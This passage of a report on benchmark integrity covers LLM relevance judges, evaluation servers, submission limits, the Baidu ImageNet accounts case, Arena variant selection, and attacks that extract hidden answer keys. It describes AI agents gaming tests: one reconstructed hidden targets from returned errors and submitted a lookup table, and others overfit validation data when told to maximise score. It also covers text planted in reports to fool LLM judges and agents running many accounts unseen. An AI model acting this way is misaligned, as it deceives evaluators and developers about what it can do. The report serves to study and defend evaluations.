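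Some newer methods choose each document according to which systems have done well so far. In *move-to-front pooling*, a system whose last document was relevant moves to the front of the queue. Buckley and colleagues calculate that, with the same budget as a pool with k at 50, this would find 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while judging only 48% of the irrelevant ones. A system that starts badly but improves further down its list has fewer of its documents judged. Soboroff and Awad warn that reducing the number of judgments in this way can tie a collection more closely to the systems that took part.

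None of this gives an entrant an easy way to cheat, because a human assessor still has to judge the documents relevant. TREC also forbids entrants from using their results in advertising, which removes a motive to cheat that AI developers have.

### When a language model is the assessor

Cheating becomes much easier if a program does the judging. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open reproduction of a relevance assessor from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It has a large language model (LLM) grade how relevant a passage is to a query, usually from 0 to 3. TREC tried it in 2024 in its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and writes an answer from what it finds. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared how the program and human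 assessors ranked 77 search runs from 19 teams. The rankings were so similar (a τ of 0.89 on one measure) that the researchers concluded the program could replace the assessors for this purpose.

Clarke and Dietz dispute this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They argue that much of the agreement comes from weak systems that any judge could tell apart from good ones. Among the best 20 systems, τ falls to 0.51, so the program and the assessors disagree about the order of nearly one pair in four. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 topics.

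Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had also entered a run designed to exploit the program. The team gathered the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth when the program judged it and 28th when people did.

The trick works because, as TREC programme committee chair Ian Soboroff put it, "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." Human assessors form an opinion of a document only when they read it, but if the judge is a public program, anyone with the program, the topics and the documents can work out the answer key before submitting. The test is then no longer blind, even though the organisers run the program only after the deadline.

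An honest developer can fall into the same trap. Clarke and Dietz took the runs from the 2024 track and re-sorted each one by the program's grades. This improved the results according to human assessors, so a sensible developer would want to do it. But when the program also did the scoring, 12 systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard ranking measure, while human assessors gave the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the best five, τ was −0.40, so the program put most pairs in the opposite order to the assessors. Using a different model as judge may not remove the problem entirely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges favour search systems that use LLMs.

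Cost is a good argument for automatic judging. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM writes a small grading program for each topic, at a cost of $0.17 to $0.49. On three older TREC collections, these programs agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as a strong LLM judge did. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) say in *Auto-Judge* that a large campaign such as TREC easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, and that people still cannot cover everything. In the 2025 RAG track, assessors judged answers to 22 of the 105 topics. Judging all 105 would cut the random error from the choice of topics by more than half. An organiser must therefore choose between a noisy score from people and a steadier score from an automatic judge that may be biased, and the bias grows as more entrants build the judge into their systems.

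TREC tracks increasingly use LLM judges. According to TREC Auto-Judge, a track set up to compare such judges, each track chooses its own judge with little evidence that it is the best choice. In its call for new tracks for 2027, TREC (2026) describes automatic assessment as a research topic rather than accepted practice. Organisers may propose it but must say how they will validate it, and agreement with past TREC rankings is not enough. Every proposal must also include a plan for judging without NIST's resources, which will probably push more tracks towards automatic methods.

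The comparison track uses late judging to test LLM judges. In August 2026 it released anonymised runs from two other tracks, and developers had until 14 October to submit their judges' predictions of the scores. The human judgements were to become available only after the November conference, so no LLM judge could have trained on them. In a pilot on the 2025 tracks, Farzi and colleagues used two open models with UMBRELA's instructions to grade the RAG track's written answers. The models' rankings agreed with the official one at a τ of only about 0.5. On another track, on the trustworthiness of news, a crude formula based on keywords and length did better than either model.

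### Agents that write research reports

A research agent returns a written report, which assessors need a different kind of answer key to mark. They read the documents that the entrants found and turn the important points into *nuggets*, which are short facts or questions that a good report should cover. They then check whether the cited documents support each sentence and mark which nuggets the report covers. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that assessors do not check whether a sentence is true, only whether its source supports it, and that shuffling a report's sentences would not change its score.

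An agent cannot find these nuggets by searching the web or reading files in its test environment, because nobody writes them until the agent has finished. As at CASP, the organiser does not need to forbid any tools to protect the answer key. TREC does require reports to cite a fixed document collection, mainly so that assessors can check the sources.

The agent may still be able to guess the nuggets. For *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible that first writes its own list of nuggets and then looks for sentences to cover them. Asked about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it wrote a question that was also on the assessors' secret list, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. To test how far such guessing could go, the researchers gave Crucible the whole list and the LLM judge's instructions, and it scored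 between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures. But when they compared one report from this version with an ordinary one, they could not agree on which had more relevant facts. This single comparison doesn't suggest a near-perfect system.

Guessing is easier if a model helped to write the test. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers generated topics automatically from groups of related search queries, then used OpenAI models to break each topic into parts, which people checked and edited. Assessors graded each document by how many of those parts it covered. An agent built on a similar model would probably divide the topic in much the same way.

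Agents also check their own work, and whether this spoils the test depends on the judge. Crucible, for example, can discard any sentence that its source does not support. This is good practice if human assessors mark the report. But when Dietz and colleagues ran this check with the same instructions that a 2025 track gave its automatic judge, the score for supported citations rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their methods looked equally good. In another track, where people checked the citations, their methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

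Entrants who know the judge's instructions cannot always predict its grades. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that graded documents with UMBRELA's instructions and kept those that at least one of two models graded 2 or higher. The official scoring also used UMBRELA and the same threshold, but it accepted only 45.5% of those documents. The most likely reason is that the organisers used a different model. In the team's own tests, one model graded 76% of the pooled documents 2 or higher, while another did so for only 49%. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore offers some protection, at least against entrants who do not try several models.

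Automatic judging can also score answers too low. On 25 topics from the same track, human assessors found that the team's written answers covered 46% of the essential nuggets, while the automatic method put the figure at 8%. That gap makes the automatic figure useless as a measure of what the answers contained, though one team's results are not enough to tell whether the ranking of entrants also changed.

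A report can also contain text that influences the judge. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers misled an LLM into calling an irrelevant document perfectly relevant. An agent trained on an LLM's grades might learn to write such text without anyone intending it. The trace would show no forbidden search or file, so the organiser would have to check the report itself. Human assessors are harder to fool in this way, though good prose may still sway them.

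Judging answers after submission does not keep the questions secret. For TREC's 2025 track on choosing between language models, NIST's assessors tested each draft question on three models and revised it until none gave a good answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) identifies two of the three as OpenAI models. If NIST used OpenAI's own service, the company received the questions before the contest began.

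The main drawback is the labour of judging, which has to be repeated for reports whenever there is a new system. A document keeps its identifier, so assessors' judgement of it can be reused for every later search engine that returns it. But each agent writes a new report, and Soboroff and Awad note that nobody can match it to the reports that assessors have already marked. A developer who wants to compare two versions of an agent has to pay people to read both sets of reports or trust an automatic judge. TREC participants wait one to three months for their scores, and the next round is a year away.

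Once TREC releases its judgements, they become training material, and how long they remain useful depends on who trains on them. Irankhah and colleagues used 22 topics from the 2025 track to tune their 2026 system, as TREC intends. New topics each year keep the contest blind, but old rounds, like those of CASP, are no longer blind. Agent in the Loop, a contest for agents that help to write scientific overviews, draws its tasks from overviews not yet published. People and LLM judges mark the results afterwards. The organisers of TREC's comparison track have chosen to delay the release of their human judgements. Developers submit their judges' output, and an online service returns the scores.

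## Answers locked on a server: submission limits and private splits

TREC's entrants wait months for their scores because people have to judge the results first. An *evaluation server* can return a score within minutes because the organiser already has the answer key. Entrants run their systems on the published test questions and upload a file of predictions. The server compares the file with the key and sends back only a score.

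PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, ran from 2005 to 2012 and worked this way in its later rounds. In 2010 it had 20 kinds of object and 19,737 images, while ImageNet's contest began that year with 1,000 kinds and about 1.46 million images. ImageNet's organisers released the test answers after the first round but kept those for later rounds hidden. GLUE, launched in 2018, was a similar server for language, with nine tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answers to some of its test sets had already appeared elsewhere.

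None of these three benchmarks ended because its test answers leaked. PASCAL VOC stopped after 2012, and ImageNet held its last contest in 2017, when most entrants were already doing very well. Programs matched GLUE's estimate of human performance within about a year, and its designers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Researchers still use ImageNet, but they mostly report results on its validation images, whose answers are public, so the version they usually use is not blind.

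On the shipping-register test, the developer needed 100 scores to work out the answer key by changing one answer at a time. Collecting them would take 20 days with a limit of five submissions a day, or 50 weeks with a limit of two a week.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

Kaggle adds a second protection by showing a public score during the contest and using a separate private score to decide the winners. Roelofs and colleagues describe how Kaggle divides the test questions between the two scores at random and doesn't tell entrants which are which, so they have to answer them all.

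Suppose the institute makes 30 of its 100 register questions public in this sense and keeps 70 private. The developer again changes one answer at a time. Changing an answer to a private question doesn't change the public score. The developer therefore learns which 30 questions count toward the public score and what their answers are, but nothing about the answers to the other 70, which are used for the final ranking.

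A copy of Kaggle's help pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives the usual limit as five submissions a day per team, whatever its size. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* reproduces the full rules of one older contest. Each person could use only one account, on pain of disqualification. Two teams could merge only if their combined submissions did not exceed what a single team could have made by that date. At five a day, a single team could have made 150 submissions by day 30, so two teams with 80 each could not have merged. Without that rule, friends could enter separately, collect several times the usual number of scores and then merge.

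Before the deadline, each team chose up to two submissions for the final ranking, without knowing their private scores. Kaggle counts whichever chosen entry scores higher on the private part. If a team chooses none, Kaggle normally uses the entries with the highest public scores.

The small number matters because a private score also contains luck. In *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking*, a forum thread on the contest platform DrivenData, an entrant learned that the organisers would automatically pick each team's best submission on the hidden data. The entrant objected that anyone could then improve their chances by submitting more often. The organisers replied that the limit was three a day. Over 60 days, that allows 180 tries. If all were equally good and their luck independent, the best score would be about 2.7 standard deviations above its true level, compared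 with about 0.6 for the better of two. Submissions from one team tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gains would be smaller, but submitting more often would still improve a team's chances.

Kaggle's records suggest that combining submission limits with a private split works. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little sign that entrants had fitted their systems to the public part. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a contest with only 90 public examples and another whose roughly 4,000 examples came from seven people. The entrants were human and mostly worked under submission limits, so the finding does not show that a private split would be enough without limits.

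A private split does not stop an entrant from labeling all the test photographs by eye, public and private, and uploading the labels as a program's predictions. The rules of a competition run by Optiver, a trading firm, banned "hand labeling or human prediction" of the test records and required winners to hand over code that could regenerate their entry. Those rules were written when only people could do the labeling, so if an agent labels the test questions and trains a small program on its own labels, it is unclear whether this breaks them. Optiver had better protection anyway, because it scored the final entries on market data from the three months after the training period.

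### Baidu's thirty accounts

ImageNet's server had no such split, and its organisers relied on a limit of two submissions a week. In spring 2015 a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu reported results from the server in a paper called *Deep Image*. The organisers noticed irregularities on 14 May, and ImageNet (2015) reported on 2 June that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 from 15 to 19 March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

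The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's. In the statement, they asked Baidu not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months, though press reports described Baidu as disqualified. The request covered all of ImageNet's tasks because their datasets overlapped.

The same statement includes the team's apology, signed by its leader, Ren Wu, which calls the excess submissions a mistake. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed him. Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules. His defence depended on the wording of the rule, which ImageNet (2015) had quoted in its first notice: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". In a reply quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, Wu argued that "you" meant one person, and his paper had five authors.

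On Wu's reading, the team could have made ten submissions a week, or nearly 240 in all, so 200 would have been within the limit. But more than 40 in five days would have exceeded it, and five people don't need 30 accounts. Still, the limit was carelessly worded. Kaggle's rules, by contrast, specify that a team of five gets the same number of submissions as a team of one.

The organisers thought the extra submissions could have brought a "small but potentially significant" advantage, and a rough calculation supports this. The test had 100,000 images, so the measured error rate of a program that gets 5% of them wrong would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good and independent programs would gain about 0.19 points, or less if the programs were similar. Such a gain would hardly reflect better object recognition, but it could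 matter because the leading companies' results that spring were only a few tenths of a point apart. The organisers also worried that the team could have used the scores to decide which research ideas to pursue, an advantage this calculation doesn't include.

### Publishing the best of 27 variants

A developer can follow every rule about accounts and still benefit from extra scores by testing several versions of a system in private and publishing only the best one. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote rather than with an answer key. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Developers can also test unreleased models there under anonymous labels and see the results privately.

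In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 such variants from Meta on the site shortly before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They argue that developers who can pick the best of many scores get an unfair advantage over those who submit once. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and they disclose this.

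Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. In an earlier response, it had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a developer who sees the scores before choosing which variant to release will still end up with a flattering one on the public list.

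How flattering depends on the noise. Suppose n variants are equally good, with a true score of μ, and each measured score differs from μ by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest measured score then has an expected value of

μ + mₙσ, where mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and the integral runs over all real numbers. For n = 27, mₙ is 2.0, so publishing only the best of 27 identical models adds two standard deviations to the score.

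Singh and colleagues also provide a way to estimate σ. They submitted one of Cohere's models twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 11 and the expected gain from 27 variants is about 22 points. A model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of decided votes against the lower-rated model. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which implies a σ of about 4.9. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Arena's figure can be scaled to its current minimum of 1,000 votes.

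| Source of the noise estimate | σ | Gain from best of 3 | Gain from best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, identical entries | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| Arena, scaled to 1,000 votes | 8.5 | 7 | 17 |
| Arena, 3,000 votes | 4.9 | 4 | 10 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each variant gets. Arena is right that the two identical entries scored within the expected error of each other. But four other models ranked between them, so random error of this size can still move a model several places.

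Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but its results are harder to use. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the body of the paper reports about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on an earlier version, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

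The winner's lead can be split into luck and quality. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's measured score will be about 2.0 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average of the 27, and a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead will come from quality. With both σ and τ at 11 points, the winner leads by about 31 points, half of which come from quality. Quality here means only that Arena's voters prefer the model, possibly for its style.

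The remedy for the other half is to score the winner again on fresh votes, much as Kaggle chooses winners on questions that gave entrants no feedback. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, with no fixed maximum. If a model had anonymous tests before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. If the average combines 1,000 old votes that have a 17-point bias with 3,000 new ones, about 4 points of the bias remain. Fresh votes do not remove all of the developer's advantage, because Arena also shares conversations from the private tests to help developers improve their models.

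Small tests are much more vulnerable. If agent A has a 70% chance of answering each of the 100 register questions correctly on every attempt, its score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs. The best of 27 runs would average about 79, close to the 80 that agent B scores without picking its best run. The gain would be smaller if A always got the same questions right, but agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next.

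### What a limit should count

Agents have made it easy to produce many variants of a submission. *LLM Agents Help Win Kaggle Competition with 600K Lines of Code* (Coleman, 2026) describes a team that used three language models to run 850 experiments and won a Kaggle contest in March 2026. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko says agents wrote essentially all his code for a contest in which his team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. Organisers often encourage the use of agents. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules* calls coding agents "allowed and expected", and ARC Prize, which runs a contest on Kaggle, has a starter kit that uploads a submission with a single command.

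Submission limits can work even when variants are easy to produce, because they cap the number of test scores a team receives, not the number of experiments it runs. A limit of five submissions a day allows 155 scores in a 31-day month. A team that runs 850 experiments in that time has to judge most of them on its own training data, as organisers intend.

Evading a submission limit has also become easier. In 2015 somebody at Baidu had to set up and track 30 accounts, and a colleague might have objected. An agent with a browser could do the same work alone, perhaps without its developer knowing. Organisers therefore need to know who is behind each account. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took submissions from September to November 2026, required each team to email its members' names, affiliations and account names and wait for approval. Each person could join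 only one team. These checks make false accounts harder to create, but a company can still enter ten real employees as ten teams.

A submission limit can apply to a person, a company, a model or the whole test, and the right choice depends on who can combine the scores. A limit per person gives a large laboratory more scores than a small one, and it needs a rule that submissions by a person's agents count toward that person's limit. Kaggle limits each team's submissions and forbids private code sharing between teams, but it can hardly police conversations between two teams in the same office.

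For commercial AI developers, submission limits should probably apply to the whole company, because employees can pool what they learn. ImageNet's organisers took this view when they asked all of Baidu, not just Wu's team, to stop submitting. A company-wide limit is hard on unrelated groups that share an employer, and it doesn't cover contractors and start-ups that test a modified copy of the company's model.

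A submission limit per model does little to restrict a developer who can enter many models. Meta's 27 variants would each have had a separate allowance, and Cohere's identical entries show that a developer can enter the same model under two names. Singh and colleagues suggest capping the number of variants each developer can test at once, for example at three, and publishing every result. Testing only three variants would cut the 22-point gain to about 9, but a developer who kept replacing them could still test 27 in nine batches. Publishing every result is the more useful part of the proposal, because readers could then see how many tries a score took.

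Some contests limit the total number of submissions. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* set a maximum for the whole contest as well as for each day. In the forum thread *what is the maximum number of submission per day?* on the research platform Synapse, an organiser allows each team five scored submissions in total. An agent can learn very little about 100 answers from five scores, however many variants it has produced.

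An organiser could go further and limit the total number of scores the test will ever return, across all entrants. False accounts would then be useless for extracting more of the answer key, because they would all count towards the same limit. But one entrant could use up every score and leave none for its rivals, so the organiser would have to reserve a share for each company, which would again require checking identities.

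For a test of agents, the most defensible rule seems to be a fixed number of scores per company over the test's whole life, counting private trials. Developers will rightly complain that, say, five scores cannot guide months of work, so the organiser can also publish practice questions of the same kind, with answers, for unlimited use.

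## How returned scores reveal a hidden answer key

The developer who changes one answer at a time on the shipping-register test is trying to steal the answer key, but returned scores can also spoil a test when nobody intends to cheat. An entrant tries a change, sees the score rise, keeps the change and tries another. Some of these changes improve the system, while others only happen to suit the hidden questions. *Adaptive overfitting* means fitting a system to a particular hidden test by using scores the test returned earlier. Roelofs and colleagues measure it as the gap between a system's error rate on the hidden test and its error rate on the whole population of cases the test was drawn from.

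### How quickly scores go wrong

Let n be the number of hidden answers and k the number of submissions. A submission has a measured error rate on the n questions and a true error rate, which it would have on an endless supply of similar questions. If the entrant fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, a standard bound applies, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take as their starting point:

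P(at least one measured error rate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin that covers all k scores with 95% confidence: ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 hidden answers, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for one submission, 3.6 for a thousand and 4.7 for a million. The gain from publishing the best of many identical models on Chatbot Arena grows slowly in the same way.

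The bound fails once the entrant uses earlier scores to choose a submission, because that submission depends on the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt show that the error can then grow as √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large, whereas going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions fixed in advance widens the margin only from 3.6 to 4.4 points.

### A good score from random guesses

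Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. For a test with yes-or-no answers, it has four steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Here is a tiny example with five questions and three kept lists.

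| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| List A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| List B | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
| List C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Majority vote | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

Three random lists would seldom combine this well, but the method works reliably with many lists. On 4,000 questions, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The kept lists average about 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question. A vote among hundreds of them adds up these small advantages, while their random errors largely cancel.

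The vote's expected score is approximately Φ(√(k/πn)), with Φ as in the formula for the best of several variants. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. For a contest of that size, the formula gives:

| Random lists submitted | Lists kept | Public score of the vote | Private score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 50 | 53.6% | 50% |
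| 1,000 | about 500 | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | about 2,000 | 71.4% | 50% |

The private score stays at 50%, and the attacker doesn't need to know which questions are public.

Small tests are much easier to attack. On the 100-question register test with no private part, a vote among 100 random lists would score about 71, slightly above the 70 that agent A earns honestly. The attack needs only one adaptive step, because only the final submission depends on earlier scores. A developer could do something similar in good faith by training many variants of a system, keeping those that score well and letting them vote. This is an ordinary way to improve predictions, but the resulting score reflects some luck as well as any skill the variants have.

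### Scores that reveal several answers at once

Many contests ask for probabilities and score them by *log-loss*, the average of −ln p over all questions, where p is the probability the entrant gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better. Log-loss can reveal far more about the answer key than a count of right answers can.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two images and three possible categories. For the first image, the entrant submits probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, so the penalty is 2, 1 or about 0.70, depending on which category is right. For the second, the entrant submits e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, for a penalty of 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the server returns an average of 3, the two penalties total 6, so they must be 2 and 4. The first image therefore belongs to the first category and the second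 image to the second. All nine combinations give different totals, so one score always reveals both answers.

Whitehill tried this on a Kaggle contest to classify images for cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three categories, and entrants could submit five times a day. He worked out four answers per submission at first and six later, and had all 512 after 98 submissions. Without training an image classifier, he got a log-loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth among 848 contestants (others had the same score).

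The final ranking used a larger set, and the 512 images were about a quarter of it. Whitehill had submitted equal probabilities for all the others and dropped to 225th, which was still well above the middle of the field because the organisers counted the images whose answers he had extracted. He recommends ranking entrants only on examples for which the server has never returned a score.

### The Ladder

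Blum and Hardt's remedy is to return a new score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 5 percentage points, and starts with a recorded error R₀ of infinity. When submission number t arrives, the server does the following:

1. Compute its error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If this is below Rₜ₋₁ − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and record the result as Rₜ.
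3. Otherwise, leave the record unchanged, so that Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁.
4. Return Rₜ.

Suppose the register test uses a step of 5 points. The developer answers "yes" to everything and gets 48% wrong, which the server rounds to 50%. Changing the first answer brings the error to 47% or 49%. Neither is below 45%, so the server returns 50% either way, and the developer can't tell whether the first answer should be "yes" or "no".

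With a suitable step η, the Ladder guarantees that the returned error stays close to the true error of the best submission so far, whatever strategy is used. The gap is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. The proof relies on the fact that the recorded error can fall only about 1/η times, so even a very long series of responses contains little information about the answer key. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(ln k / n).

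These formulas describe how the error grows, but the actual guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 public answers, 1,000 submissions and the most favourable step, Blum and Hardt's bound guarantees only that the returned error is within about 22 percentage points of the true error, at 95% confidence. The Ladder did much better in their simulation, where the voting attack gained no more than would be expected by luck from the best of k random lists. The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It compares the new submission with the current best submission, question by question, and requires an improvement of about one standard error.

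The Ladder deprives honest entrants of some feedback. Someone who makes a real improvement of 3 points on the register test sees no change in score and cannot tell the improvement from a mistake. On larger tests, much of the withheld feedback is noise anyway. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through the Ladder, and the top of the ranking hardly changed. On the private data, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the leader after correction for the number of comparisons.

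The Ladder also leaks information, because it still returns a nearly exact score whenever an entrant improves. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that uses these scores to choose which variables go into a statistical model. The paper proposes a variant, LadderBoot, that returns an estimate calculated from a random resample of the hidden data.

### The reusable holdout

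A *holdout* is a set of examples that a developer keeps back for checking a finished system. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to use the same holdout many times. Their method, Thresholdout, requires a public practice set as well as the hidden one, and the organiser sets a threshold T and a budget B. For each submission:

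1. The server calculates the score on the practice set and on the hidden set.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two scores differ by more than that.
3. If they don't, it returns the practice score, which the entrant could have calculated alone.
4. If they do, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

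With a threshold of 2 points, an entrant who scores 84% on the practice set and 83.5% on the hidden set would normally get back 84%. An entrant who scores 84% and 71% would get back a score close to 71% and use up one unit of budget. The server therefore reveals information about the hidden answers only to entrants who have overfitted the practice set.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof are very large. The theorem requires about 14 million hidden examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that 100 answers stay within 10 points of the truth when up to ten submissions overfit. An organiser would have to use a smaller set without the formal guarantee and choose the threshold and noise by experiment.

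Honest entrants get noisier scores and run the risk that the server will stop answering. They also need the practice set to be a fair sample of the same questions. If the hidden questions are 5 points harder, the gap between practice and hidden scores will exceed a 2-point threshold on nearly every honest submission, which will soon use up the budget.

### Why the danger rarely materialised

Kaggle uses neither method and returns scores to about five decimal places, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little adaptive overfitting there in a study that included one contest with about 35,000 submissions. They found mild signs of it in their most sensitive comparison, where the submissions with the highest public scores were more likely than teams' first submissions to show a larger gap between public and private scores than chance would explain. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples,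 even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

ImageNet is a harder test, because researchers could score their programs on its validation images as often as they liked. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from the same photo website and followed the original instructions for labelling them. Existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original validation images.

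The pattern across programs suggests that something other than overfitting caused the drop. If years of tuning had fitted programs to the old images, later programs should have lost the most. But AlexNet, an early program, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best program fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The researchers also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and found that each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones.

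They think the new images were a little harder. When they chose the images that human labellers agreed on most, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. They cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every program's accuracy by the same amount, but that would not change the ranking.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for this good record. Blum and Hardt suggest that people may imitate the Ladder without knowing it. If a researcher uses the test only to check whether a new system scores well above the previous best, small random differences never influence the next decision.

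Another explanation is that entrants' systems resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers were highly similar, and showed in theory and by experiment that a test stays reliable for longer when they are. If a thousand systems make nearly the same mistakes, their developers have far fewer than a thousand independent chances of getting a lucky score.

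A third possibility is that successful methods are simple. A winning method may consist of a few familiar choices, such as the type of network and the training schedule, and a description that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of one test.

### Whether the same reasons protect tests of agents

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this third explanation on AI agents that develop machine-learning models. On eight datasets, an agent edited training code, trained models and received scores on hidden validation data. A second copy of the agent then received the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it largely reproduced the result. In another version, the server showed the first agent only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The agent did at least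 as well with this one bit of feedback as with full scores.

This is the best evidence that agents can use a hidden test repeatedly without overfitting to it. But Bertran and colleagues also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. So the agents' good behaviour in the main experiments depended on which data they could access and what they were told to prioritise.

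In those experiments, the agent had to train a model and never saw the validation questions, so it could not submit a list of answers. Evaluation servers often accept such lists. *EdgeBench* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 134 day-long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent that took advantage of this in a task about predicting the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder. The server returned the absolute error for each test case. If a case consists of a single number, a guess of 5 with an error of 2 means that the answer is 3 or 7, and one more guess is enough to tell which. The agent treated the errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It probably needed so many because each case contained many numbers.

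The agent then submitted a lookup table, which scored 1.000 without solving the physics. The best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the difference, 0.835, in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. It measures how much this one score was inflated, not how often such inflation happens. ByteDance's researchers found the case while building and deliberately attacking their own tasks, and they revised or removed the affected tasks before publishing results.

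A human entrant could have solved the same equations, as Whitehill did with log-loss. But at five a day, 400 submissions would have taken 80 days of tedious work, and the entrant would have learned nothing about fluids from it. An agent can do that work overnight if the server accepts that many submissions.

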